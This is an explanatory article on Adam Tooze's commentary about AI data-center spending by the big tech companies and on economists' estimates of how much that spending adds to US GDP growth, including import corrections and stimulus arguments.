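# Adam Tooze on AI data-center spending and US economic growth

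## Tooze's writing on AI spending, and the charts and sources behind it

Adam Tooze, an economic historian at Columbia University, writes the newsletter Chartbook and co-hosts Foreign Policy magazine's podcast Ones and Tooze with the journalist Cameron Abadi. Since 2024 he has used both to track spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta on data centers for artificial intelligence. He counts this spending among the largest investment booms in the history of capitalism and compares its effect on the US economy to that of a government stimulus. He also thinks the good mood it creates among executives and investors shields the Trump administration from their criticism.

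A data center is a building or campus that holds thousands of servers, with their power supply and cooling. A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large networks of data centers. Here the term mainly refers to the four companies above, though some analysts add Oracle. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. Accountants record these purchases as assets and spread the cost over their expected life instead of charging it all against profit in the year of purchase, so a company can double its capex and still report healthy profits. Capex also covers more than AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all four companies build both inside and outside the United States.

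Tooze holds a named chair in history at Columbia and directs the university's European Institute, according to *Adam Tooze*, his author page at Phenomenal World. His five books include a history of German official statistics, a study of the Nazi economy and an account of the 2008 financial crisis. Chartbook has more than 160,000 subscribers, according to *The crisis whisperer*, a press profile on e-mc2.gr. When he writes about AI spending, he interprets charts and passages from the financial press, banks and international institutions, and adds his own historical and political argument. Tooze (2026) describes *The US economy in May 2026* as "the fruit of reading just a few days of coverage in one newspaper", evidently the Financial Times.

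### Essays and digests

Chartbook posts come in two main forms. The numbered essays (Chartbook 410, Chartbook 447 and so on) contain Tooze's own arguments, along with charts and quotations. In *Chartbook*, his description of the newsletter, Tooze recalls that it started as a series of charts and that he has found himself writing essays "more and more". Each Top Links post is a digest that gathers charts, excerpts and pictures from other publications under a headline, sometimes with a sentence of comment from Tooze.

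Tooze publishes far more digests than essays in *Chartbook*. His list of posts for about ten days of early September 2026 has ten Top Links digests and two numbered essays, both about the German far right. Most Top Links are for paying subscribers, and other readers see only the title and an opening line or two. Tooze also sends out free, unnumbered editions that leave out some items. Each excerpt in a digest is followed by a source line, but the free part of a paid digest often ends before that line, so non-subscribers often can't tell whether the opening words are Tooze's or come from a newspaper or a bank analyst.

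### From market worry to investment boom

Tooze's first digests on the subject are more about financial markets than construction. In *Top Links 442 AI as systemic financial risk. The economics of famine*, whose number places it around June 2024, Tooze opens by asking when the market's obsession with AI stops being good news and becomes a danger to the financial system. The free opening of *Top Links 470 Gaza cash shortage. Data center capex surge*, probably from July, covers only cash machines in Gaza, not the data-center spending mentioned in the title. In the free opening of *Top Links 501 Nvidia, AI and macroeconomics. Dürer and the wire factory*, published on September 2, 2024, Tooze laments that a single company's earnings report had become bigger news than the official US figures for inflation and jobs. The title indicates that the company was Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

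The lead item of Tooze's *Top Links 558 Lending against chips. Cuba's oil collapse*, from November 2024, was loans with chips as collateral, but the free opening is again about something else, Americans moving away from expensive coastal areas. By early January 2025 he had turned to the spending itself. He opened *Top Links 613 The surge in big tech capex. The shipbuilding boom* by calling the surge one of the most dramatic trends in the US economy in 15 years. The free part ends there, without a figure or a source, so the line is probably his own caption to someone else's chart.

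Tooze (2025) quoted a Financial Times passage about an "arms race" in data centers in the digest *Hyper-scaling. Rotterdam. Crossing Africa by car and Napoleon IV*. The digest is undated but probably appeared around the start of September 2025, because another excerpt in it refers to the year as having four months to go. On September 19, Tooze and Abadi devoted an episode of Ones and Tooze to AI, starting from the figure of $400 billion in infrastructure spending. Tooze published Chartbook 410, *Malign coincidence*, on September 23.

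Tooze begins his own extended argument about the boom in that essay. Before it, he had mostly published other people's material on capex under his own headlines. The essay is about politics, and its main claim is that the hyperscalers and the Trump movement are both racing to settle the future by 2028. Tooze leaves the "more straight forwardly economic and technical dimensions" to later posts and podcasts. To illustrate the mood, he cites Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, talking casually about misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars.

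Tooze returned to the theme on December 29, 2025, in *The malign coincidence revisited*, which approaches it through the simultaneous surge in US stocks and gold. The Ones and Tooze episode *The AI Economy*, released on February 13, 2026, covers the economics more fully, discussing at least $650 billion of planned spending and its short-term stimulus to the economy. The next day, Foreign Policy published part of the conversation in Abadi's *Is This What an Economic Bubble Looks Like?* (2026).

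The free opening of Tooze's *Top Links 1096 America's AI import boom*, from May 8, 2026, attributes much of the US trade deficit's widening, which came despite record tariffs, to AI investment. Two days later, Chartbook 447 described the balance sheets of Alphabet and Amazon as propped up by the inflated valuations of AI companies that are also their biggest cloud customers. Tooze made his boldest claim in June 2026, in *What times are these?* (Chartbook 451). Although he says he dislikes naming "central dynamics of capitalism", he writes that AI has clearly been "the driving force of US capital accumulation" since 2022, ahead of finance, oil and the arms industry.

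### The charts and what they measure

Writers on the boom use three kinds of number, which are easy to confuse. Company spending is a sum of money, such as $650 billion a year. Share of GDP is that sum as a percentage of the economy. Contribution to growth depends on how much spending changes from one year to the next, so spending that stayed at 2 percent of GDP for a decade would add almost nothing to growth, even though it was large throughout.

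Chartbook 410 has two charts on the scale of the boom. The first, from the Financial Times, is about company spending and illustrates Tooze's sentence on the unprecedented amounts that America's leading tech firms are spending on AI capacity. The second, from the Economist, supports the claim that this is one of the largest investment booms in the history of capitalism, a judgment Tooze credits to the Economist. Comparisons across centuries normally use shares of GDP, since dollar totals from the railway age mean little today. Tooze's text quotes no figure from either chart and names neither article, so readers have to take the historical claim mostly on the Economist's authority.

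The "Hyper-scaling" digest also gives spending figures, but for data centers worldwide. The Financial Times cites a forecast by Morgan Stanley analysts that this spending will reach almost $3 trillion by 2029. Only $1.4 trillion of that would be capital spending by the big tech groups, so outside investors and developers would have to provide most of the rest.

Tooze first gives AI spending as a share of GDP in the February 2026 podcast, where he does the arithmetic himself. In the excerpt that Abadi published, he divides $650 billion by a $30 trillion economy and gets about 2 percent, up from half a percent and then 1.5 percent. He gives no figure for the spending's contribution to growth in Chartbook 410, 447 or 451, although estimates were in circulation. Lisa Shallet of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, quoted in Fortune (2025), put it at roughly one percentage point in September 2025.

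Much of the remaining material is about finance. *Concentration risk. The middle technology trap*, a digest from about November 2025, excerpts the International Monetary Fund on the stock market, where seven technology companies made up 33 percent of the S&P 500 index. Tooze reads the Fund as less worried about overvaluation, which it considers milder than in the dot-com bubble of the 1990s, than about this concentration. *AI in the bond market. How the UK ended coal* again uses the Financial Times, this time for a projection by the investment firm Apollo that hyperscalers will be half of the ten largest corporate borrowers in the US investment-grade bond market by 2030. For the December essay on stocks and gold, Tooze took a statistical test for "exploding" prices from researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In Chartbook 447, he quotes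 a Financial Times piece with Goldman Sachs profit figures, which show that Alphabet and Amazon booked $53 billion of "other income" in the first quarter of 2026, $49 billion of it from their stakes in private companies.

Chartbook 447 also discusses what Tooze calls "the graph of the moment", which he traces to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in the summer of 2025. It plots scenarios for how AI might eventually affect the US economy, including one in which output shoots up without limit and another in which it collapses. The graph is not evidence of how building data centers is affecting the economy now.

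### How big, and compared with what

In Chartbook 410 Tooze writes that the AI boom is the only investment boom in the West that rivals the scale of the capital investment behind China's growth. He gives no figures, and the comparison does not hold up as a share of the economy. China has invested around 40 percent of its GDP for most of the past two decades, against the 2 percent that Tooze calculates for the AI companies. Total American business investment is a fairer benchmark. According to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), US companies were spending $4.3 trillion a year on offices, factories, machinery and software when the four hyperscalers announced plans for $650 billion. Those plans equal about 15 percent of the total, or somewhat less without the four companies' spending abroad. That is a very large share for four companies, but still far from a Chinese-style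 investment economy. Tooze's comparison works better for the absolute sums, or for how fast a single industry has scaled up.

By February 2026 Tooze was ranking the boom more exactly, in terms a reader can check. In the conversation with Abadi he describes it as roughly comparable to earlier American technology booms, but below the railway booms of the nineteenth century and well below wartime spending or Japanese real estate in the 1980s.

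Estimates of the companies' spending vary. The Financial Times passage in the "Hyper-scaling" digest gives costs of "up to $200bn" for 2024, with a doubling projected for 2025. It names the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the hyperscalers, so the figure seems to leave out Meta. For 2025, totals for all four companies range from $359 billion, Bloomberg's count as reported by Axios, to about $410 billion in a 2026 Tom's Hardware article on their capex. The same four had spent $31 billion a decade earlier.

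Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* explains why such counts disagree. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, found that each company defines capex in its own way when it talks to investors. The main problem is finance leases, under which a company rents an asset on terms so close to ownership that accounting rules treat the deal much like a purchase on credit. If one company buys a $10 billion data center and another gets an identical one through a finance lease, the second company's headline capex may or may not include it. To get a consistent series, Epoch AI used the companies' regulatory filings and added cash spending to new finance leases for each. On that basis, five companies, the four plus Oracle, spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, which also complicates calendar-year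 totals.

Epoch AI's series shows capex growing by 70 percent a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Working backwards at that rate puts the five companies' 2024 capex between $265 billion and $295 billion, depending on whether the starting point is the group's projection for 2026 or its total for 2025. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that $200 billion is too low for the whole group.

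The four companies' spending plans for 2026 have risen during the year. In February their guidance added up to about $650 billion. By October, according to the Fortune report "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree", Amazon was planning about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These figures add up to about $740 billion, using the top of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges.

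| Year | Who is included | Capex | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google | up to $200 billion | Financial Times, in a digest by Tooze |
| 2025 | Four companies | $359 billion | Bloomberg, via Axios |
| 2025 | Four companies | about $410 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| 2025 | Four companies and Oracle, with finance leases | nearly $500 billion | Epoch AI |
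| 2026, plans in February | Four companies | about $650 billion | Bloomberg, via Axios |
| 2026, plans in October | Four companies | about $740 billion | Fortune, October 2026 |
| 2026, if the trend continues | Four companies and Oracle, with finance leases | $770 billion | Epoch AI |

Wider definitions give larger totals. In June, Fortune (2026) put spending by the five companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and many start-ups at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year for the next few years. The growth rate also depends on the base used. The October plans would more than double spending in a single year if measured against Bloomberg's $359 billion for 2025, but would raise it by about 80 percent if measured against $410 billion. The 80 percent rise is close to what Bloomberg's own pair of figures showed in February.

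## How data-center spending enters GDP, and how much growth it accounts for

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes the American figures every quarter, gets to it by adding up what buyers spend:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

In the formula for GDP, C is consumer spending, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Investment covers long-lasting things used in production, such as machines, offices, software and research, plus new housing and any change in stocks of unsold goods. It doesn't include buying shares, such as Nvidia's. Nearly everything a hyperscaler spends on an American data center counts as investment, though under several headings.

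In the GDP accounts, servers and the AI chips inside them count as equipment, in the category "computers and peripheral equipment". This is part of a wider group, information processing equipment, which also includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Software counts as an intellectual property product, as does research and development. The data-center building and any power plant that supplies it count as structures. Most of the money goes on the servers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives the example of a modern rack of 72 AI chips, which costs about $4.5 million including its share of land, building, power and cooling. The rack itself accounts for roughly two-thirds of that.

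None of these headings is specific to AI, so economists use the categories that seem closest, which also include office laptops and payroll software. Company capex is also an imprecise measure of AI investment. It includes land, which is not output, and servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, as Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*.

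A finished data center adds to GDP through the services it sells. A household's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign company's rental of Google's computers in the United States counts as an American export. A carmaker's subscription isn't counted separately, because the price of its cars already includes it. Most of the estimates below cover only the building phase, not these sales.

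### Why imports come off

Consumption, investment and government spending include what Americans buy, wherever it was made. Suppose Microsoft pays $1 million for a server assembled in Mexico. Investment rises by $1 million, although nothing was produced in the US. Imports also rise by $1 million, and subtracting them leaves GDP unchanged.

The GDP formula subtracts imports only to remove foreign output already included in the other components, which is why BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) calls imports "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP." Many people wrongly conclude from the minus sign that imports shrink the economy.

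The correction for imports is very large for AI, whereas it is small for an office block built by local contractors. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, estimate that about 90 percent of the equipment for high-technology sectors comes from abroad. This is a gross figure, so the equipment that the United States exports has not been subtracted.

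The correction may go a little too far. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and Taiwanese factories make them. Carpinelli and colleagues raise the possibility that the accounts don't fully record Nvidia's earnings from chip design as exports of services, which would understate the American share of the value. They also suspect that statisticians sometimes misclassify AI servers as ordinary business inputs, which would leave those servers out of investment.

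### A worked example

A component's contribution to growth is the change in that component divided by the previous period's GDP:

Contribution = (spending this year − spending last year) ÷ last year's GDP

In round numbers, Tooze told Abadi that planned spending was $650 billion in a $30 trillion economy, or about 2 percent. The contribution to GDP growth depends on the increase in spending. Bloomberg counted $359 billion of spending by the companies in 2025, so the increase would be $291 billion, just under 1 percentage point of GDP. That is an upper limit, because imported equipment doesn't add to GDP. If half of the extra money pays for imports, the contribution drops to about half a point. If servers are two-thirds of the cost and 90 percent of them come from abroad, it would be nearer 0.4 points.

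The example counts all the spending as American, but some of it goes to other countries. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of hyperscalers' capital spending goes to the United States. Applying that share would lower the one-point upper limit to about 0.7 points and the half-point figure to a little over 0.3.

It also doesn't account for prices. Headline growth rates are "real", meaning that the BEA has removed inflation. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026), so part of the extra spending went to higher prices. For most of the past few decades the bias was the opposite, with real investment in computers growing faster than dollar spending, because statisticians treat a faster chip at the same price as a price cut.

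Finally, the example compares whole years, whereas the BEA usually reports quarterly growth at an annualized rate, the rate that would result if the quarter's pace lasted for a year. Annualizing roughly multiplies the quarterly change by four. If the whole $291 billion increase in the yearly rate of spending came in a single quarter, its gross contribution would be almost 4 points in that quarter and zero in the next three, so one strong quarter is poor evidence of a trend.

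### The estimates for early 2025

The best-known figure comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated in September 2025 that information processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP but 92 percent of its growth in the first half of the year. Without those categories, GDP would have grown at an annualized rate of 0.1 percent (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). Furman himself said this did not mean that the economy would have stood still if nobody had built data centers.

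*Spending on AI data centers is so massive* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Renaissance Macro Research, an investment research firm, had already found in July that the same categories had added more to growth so far that year than consumer spending. A category's contribution to growth depends on how fast it grows as well as its size. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of the economy, and in the first quarter of 2025 it was roughly 17 times as large as business investment in information processing equipment and software. But that investment grew at an annualized rate of 36 percent in the quarter, which, at 4 percent of GDP, adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth. Consumer spending added 0.4 points, which means it was growing at only about 0.6 percent a year.

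Neither Furman nor Renaissance Macro subtracts imports. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy start with the same broad categories and subtract imports of technology goods. This lowers the contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3, because imports of computers and parts rose at an annualized rate of 236 percent, partly as companies stocked up ahead of tariffs. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the net contribution over the nine months at around 20 percent of growth, although their rounded figures work out closer to 15 percent.

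Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in those three quarters, so on this measure it contributed much more to growth than technology did. The comparison slightly understates technology's relative contribution, because the consumption figures still include imported clothes, cars and phones. Even before the import correction, the gap between the two in the first half of the year was probably smaller than Renaissance Macro's claim suggests. J.P. Morgan put the gross contribution of AI-related capex at 1.1 points, nearly equal to the average for consumer spending in the later data.

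Panday and Gruenwald, of S&P Global, compare spending with its earlier trend. Companies were buying more software every year long before ChatGPT, so it would be odd to credit AI with all of the increase. They estimate that US GDP was about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been if spending on equipment, software, research, data centers and power had kept to its 2011–2022 trend. This estimate seems to describe the level of GDP. If so, the gap built up over several years and doesn't represent half a point of growth in one quarter. They also attribute 80 percent of the growth in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025 to data centers and related technology. Private domestic demand excludes trade by definition, so spending on imported servers counts in full.

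Revisions to GDP have since weakened Furman's 92 percent figure. When he made his calculation, the official data had GDP shrinking at a 0.6 percent rate in the first quarter of 2025 and growing at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent. The chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown 2026) now shows rates of 0.1 and 4 percent. If technology's contribution stayed the same, its share of growth would fall from 92 to about 70 percent because total growth was higher. When growth is weak, even small revisions can change these shares a lot. The shares are meaningless in a quarter when GDP falls, and contributions in percentage points are a safer guide.

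### The figures for 2026

In January 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, in which Patro and Rubinton judge that AI-related categories contributed significantly to growth in the first nine months of 2025.

Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, uses company accounts and gets a result very close to the example above. The four hyperscalers and Oracle spent about $150 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from less than $80 billion a year earlier. The increase appears to have contributed about 1 percentage point of the 6 percent rise in GDP in dollar terms. But Klein finds it hard to match the companies' figures with the BEA's and thinks it is "far less clear how much, if at all" the investment is adding to overall growth.

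Soto, Thieu and Allen, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to answer that for the same quarter with official data. They add up the contributions of software, computers, data centers and power facilities, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. The trade data don't separate business computers from household ones, so they scale the figures down by the share of capital goods in trade in capital and consumer goods combined. They warn that the power category also includes projects unrelated to AI, and they leave out communications equipment, some of which goes into data centers.

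Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* puts the net contribution of AI spending at 0.63 percentage points of the 1.6 percent growth in the first quarter of 2026. After the BEA revised growth up to 2.1 percent, the estimated contribution rose to about 0.73 points, according to the Turkish news site Harici. These revisions lowered AI's share of growth from 39 percent to 35 percent. The BEA has since revised growth up again, to 2.5 percent, in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). If the 0.73 estimate still holds, AI's share would now be under 30 percent.

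James Knightley (2026) of the bank ING shows in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that AI's share of growth depends on which spending is counted. All information processing equipment, software and data-center construction accounted for 50 percent of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Counting only computers and their accessories as equipment lowers the share to 44 percent, and subtracting net imports lowers it further, to 36 percent. Some of the remaining spending has nothing to do with AI, so he estimates AI's share at around a third. He published this in August, before the BEA raised its estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent.

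| Estimate | Period | What it includes | Imports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, via Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | Not subtracted | 92% of growth; 0.1% annualized growth without it |
| Renaissance Macro, via Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | Not subtracted | More than consumer spending |
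| Panday and Gruenwald | Second quarter of 2025 | Equipment, software, research, data centers, power | Not specified | GDP about 0.5 points larger than on the 2011–2022 trend |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | Subtracted | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
| Klein | Year to first quarter of 2026 | Capex of five companies | Not subtracted | About 1 point of 6% growth in dollar GDP |
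| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, computers, data centers, power | Partly subtracted | 0.63 points, later about 0.73 |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centers | Subtracted | 36% of growth |

Some forecasters give estimates lower or higher than these. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm, estimated in May 2026 that AI investment directly added only around 0.2 percentage points to growth. In November, Torsten Slok of Apollo put the figure at about 1.3 points, as reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). An estimate that high is hard to reconcile with the others unless it includes most imports.

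The latest GDP figures are for the third quarter of 2026. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the BEA's first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annualized rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent. In late November the BEA raised its estimate of overall growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, a revision that Brown attributes partly to stronger AI and software investment.

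But imports rose too. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compared the contribution of computer and software investment with that of imported computers and semiconductors, and found them about equal in size. Since imports are subtracted in calculating GDP, the two roughly cancel out. Taken literally, this means AI investment added almost nothing directly to growth in one of the strongest quarters in recent years.

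That is probably too harsh. Chinn's sum leaves out data-center and power-plant construction, where more of the work is American. It also leaves out inventories. A server that arrives in September and spends a month in a warehouse counts as an import in the third quarter, but as equipment investment only in the fourth. Until then it counts as inventory, and inventories rose sharply in the third quarter, as James Hamilton noted in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Some of the missing contribution may therefore be in inventories. Still, Hamilton too called the net contribution of AI investment "more modest" than the gross one.

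### Tooze's claims against the numbers

Tooze does not cite Furman's or Renaissance Macro's figures in his essays on the boom, Chartbook 410, 447 and 451. In the conversation with Abadi, he instead uses spending as a share of GDP, and calls the rise in that share "clearly a major jolt to the U.S. economy". On his numbers, the latest rise, from 1.5 to nearly 2 percent of GDP, adds about half a percentage point to growth before imports are subtracted. That is less than the upper limit in the worked example because he starts from a higher base: 1.5 percent of $30 trillion is $450 billion, well above Bloomberg's total for 2025. After imports, the contribution might be a quarter of a point. That is noticeable in an economy that normally grows by 2 or 3 percent a year, but "major jolt" describes the gross spending much better than the net contribution.

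Tooze comes closer to addressing the import problem in Top Links 1096, the May 2026 digest that attributes much of the growth in the trade deficit to AI investment. He may have taken that claim from the publication he was excerpting, but he endorsed it by choosing the headline "America's AI import boom." The imported servers that economists subtract from investment to find its net contribution to growth also widen the trade deficit.

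The trade data support him. Michael Waugh of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis used a language model to sort more than 18,000 products into AI-related and other goods. AI-related imports have more than doubled since 2023, while other imports have been flat or falling, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*. Fortune (2026) reported that the 2025 goods deficit of $1.2 trillion would have been about $194 billion smaller if AI trade had grown only as fast as other trade. Waugh's work also shows that exemptions kept the effective tariff on AI-related products at 4.5 percent at the end of 2025, against 12.1 percent on other goods, which helps explain why tariffs didn't prevent the rise in AI-related imports.

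The deficit may stay wide for some time. In US data from 1993 to 2019, Fiori and colleagues find that a typical burst of technical progress in capital goods widened the current account deficit, which includes trade in services, by about 0.2 percent of GDP for several quarters. They expect the AI boom's effect to last longer because the companies keep raising their spending plans.

The correction matters much less for Tooze's boldest claim, in Chartbook 451, about AI and capital accumulation. Capital accumulation concerns what American companies own and install, and a server in Virginia adds as much to the US capital stock whether it comes from Taiwan or Texas, so the gross figures are the right ones to use. Private fixed investment grew 7.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 4.4 percent in the second. Information processing equipment and software contributed 7.6 and 4.5 percentage points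 to that growth, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, which means all other fixed investment, taken together, shrank. Knightley finds a similar split over a longer period, with business investment outside technology falling year on year for six quarters in a row, from late 2024 to early 2026.

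## AI investment as a private stimulus, and how it is paid for

Data-center spending can make up a large part of GDP growth without having caused it, since something else might have grown in its place. Tooze makes the stronger claim that the spending itself raises growth. When Abadi asked him in February 2026 whether investment on this scale amounts to a fiscal stimulus, he said, "That's the right way of thinking about it." A fiscal stimulus is extra government spending, or a tax cut, that raises demand. Tooze explained that in Keynesian economics, investment and government spending are both "exogenous impulses" to growth, meaning they come from outside the loop in which people earn income and spend it. Households mostly spend what they earn, so their consumption can't rise much until their incomes do. But a hyperscaler can order a data center before anyone's income rises, just as a government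 can order a motorway.

A private stimulus may disappear just when the economy needs it, because companies tend to invest when profits and share prices are high and cut back when they fall. A government, by contrast, can choose to spend more in a recession, and some of its spending, such as unemployment benefits, rises automatically.

### From a company's order to wages and profits

The steps after the order are standard Keynesian reasoning. Suppose a hyperscaler spends $100 million on a data center in Virginia. Part of the money becomes wages for electricians and engineers, and part becomes profit for builders and chip designers. They spend some of it on rent, cars and restaurant meals, and the people who sell those things spend some of what they receive. Each round is smaller than the last, because people also save, pay taxes and buy imports. The rounds add up to:

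Total effect = (order × American share of the order) ÷ (1 − share re-spent on American output in each round)

If servers are two-thirds of a data center's cost and 90 percent of them are imported, $60 million of every $100 million spent goes abroad and $40 million stays in the country. If Americans then re-spend 40 cents of every dollar they receive on American output (an illustrative figure), the total effect is $67 million. A government program that paid the whole $100 million to American workers and suppliers would produce $167 million on the same assumption. Dollar for dollar, an AI data center is therefore a much weaker stimulus than a road or a school. On Tooze's numbers, the latest rise in AI investment is half a percent of GDP, which would raise demand for American output by about a third of a percent.

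Tooze has returned to this leak repeatedly in his digests. One from November is titled *Top Links 1277 AI imports. Are Japanese bonds a trap?* (2026). The free opening of *Top Links 1308 No two investment booms are alike* (2026), from December, notes that the AI boom has used much less domestic capital and labor than earlier booms. This remark may be a caption to someone else's chart, but it counts against describing the boom as a large stimulus to the American economy.

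Profits respond faster than wages. Nvidia books the revenue from a chip on delivery, while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years, so total reported profits go up at first. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki described the general relationship in 1933. The Market Monetarist's *The Forgotten Greenspan Rule* gives his equation for an economy without foreign trade:

Profits after tax = investment + capitalists' consumption + government deficit − wage earners' saving

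If investment rises by $100 and the other items stay the same, profits rise by $100. In an economy that trades, some of those profits go to foreign companies, such as chip manufacturers in Taiwan. The equation is true by definition, as The Market Monetarist stresses, so it can't show that investment caused the profits. But it helps explain why company earnings can look healthy during a building boom.

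### Comparisons with railways and other booms

In February Tooze ranked the AI boom below the railway booms of the nineteenth century. Estimates made in 2025 by the investor Paul Kedrosky support this ranking. He estimated that railway spending peaked at about 6 percent of GDP in the 1880s and that AI data centers had reached about 1.2 percent. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), put AI investment at about 1 percent of GDP.

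Their figures are lower than Tooze's 2 percent mainly because he divides four companies' planned spending for 2026 by US GDP, and those plans include data centers in other countries. The companies' spending for 2025, $359 billion to $410 billion depending on the count, equals 1.2 to 1.4 percent of GDP. Including only the 70 percent that Epoch AI assumes goes to the United States lowers the share to between 0.8 and 1 percent, close to the BIS figure.

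Other definitions give very different results. Josh Bivens, in the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, finds that data-center buildings were 0.1 percent of GDP, while all the categories that AI might affect came to 7.7 percent. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed, writing in Fortune, includes AI developers and start-ups and gets 2 to 3 percent. The highest figure for AI alone comes from a Wall Street Journal article that Tooze excerpted on September 29 in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History. Bond Ructions* (2026). The article uses the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh's projection of $10.3 trillion in investment from 2025 to 2032.

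| Share of US GDP | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Data-center buildings only | Economic Policy Institute |
| About 1% | AI-related investment | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| About 1.2% | AI data centers, 2025 | Kedrosky |
| About 2% | Four companies' worldwide plans for 2026 | Tooze, in conversation with Abadi |
| 2–3% | Five large companies, AI developers and start-ups, next few years | Ahamed, in Fortune |
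| 3.6% | Data centers and related infrastructure, projected average for 2025–2032 | Van Nieuwerburgh, in a digest by Tooze |
| 7.7% | Data centers, power, information processing equipment, software, research | Economic Policy Institute |

According to the Journal's headline, data-center spending is greater than spending on canals, railroads and the electricity grid combined. This can't be compared directly with Tooze's February ranking, which it seems to contradict, because one uses an average over eight years and the other uses Kedrosky's figure for a peak year. A projection to 2032 is also weak evidence of a historical record, since companies have yet to spend most of the $10.3 trillion.

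### What would have happened without the boom

Furman, the source of the 92 percent figure, argued that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, so other businesses and households would have spent more. He roughly guessed that this would have replaced about half of the growth from AI. Matthew Yglesias similarly argues in Slow Boring's *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy* (2025) that other industries would have used much of the money and resources that went into data centers. Ron Hetrick, a labor economist quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), puts it more strongly, saying "we have starved everything to feed one mouth." Economists call this loss of other spending crowding out.

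Construction figures in the Journal article show how hard it is to prove crowding out. In the first seven months of 2026, private data-center construction was about $9 billion higher than a year earlier, and all other private construction was about $46 billion lower. But $9 billion of extra data centers can't have used up the workers and materials for $46 billion of other construction. High interest rates probably explain more of the drop, and the AI boom may be partly responsible for those rates. Bivens lists other reasons for weak investment outside AI, including tariffs, deportations and the 2025 tax and spending law's effect on interest rates.

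Bivens objects instead that the spending was never as large as people thought. He disagrees with Deutsche Bank, which warned in September 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the United States might already be in recession without the technology companies' AI spending. The categories of spending he links to AI added 0.4 percentage points to growth in an average year from 2007 to 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. He credits AI only with the excess, about 0.35 points, and notes that imports might account for a third or more of the equipment. However, his estimate stops in mid-2025, and the companies' spending has grown a lot since.

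Bivens finds a larger effect in the stock market. American households own roughly $40 trillion of shares, and by the usual estimate they spend about 2 cents less for every dollar their shares lose. If share prices fell by a quarter, which would bring them closer to their historical ratio to earnings, households would lose $10 trillion and cut their spending by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. In the Economic Policy Institute paper, Bivens adds the two effects, rounds up generously, and gets close to 1 percent of GDP. Losing that much quickly could cause a recession. So he doubts that construction and equipment are the main way the boom supports the economy, but he agrees with Tooze that the economy has come to depend on it.

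A Keynesian could reply to Furman and Yglesias that crowding out depends on how busy the economy already is, although Tooze doesn't make this argument in his essays on the boom. If electricians are out of work and factories have spare capacity, a new data center can use them without taking them from anyone else. Slow Boring likewise allows that more money in circulation creates real activity if workers or resources are idle. When everyone is already busy, the extra orders push up wages and prices, and the Federal Reserve may keep interest rates higher in response.

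Tooze's view of credit, in his December 2025 essay on shares and gold (Chartbook 422), is also a partial reply. He draws on Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard, who argues that lenders create more credit when they feel optimistic and rejects the idea that borrowers compete for a fixed pool of funds. If that is right, a loan for a data center doesn't have to come at the expense of a loan for a house, although more credit still can't supply more electricity or memory chips.

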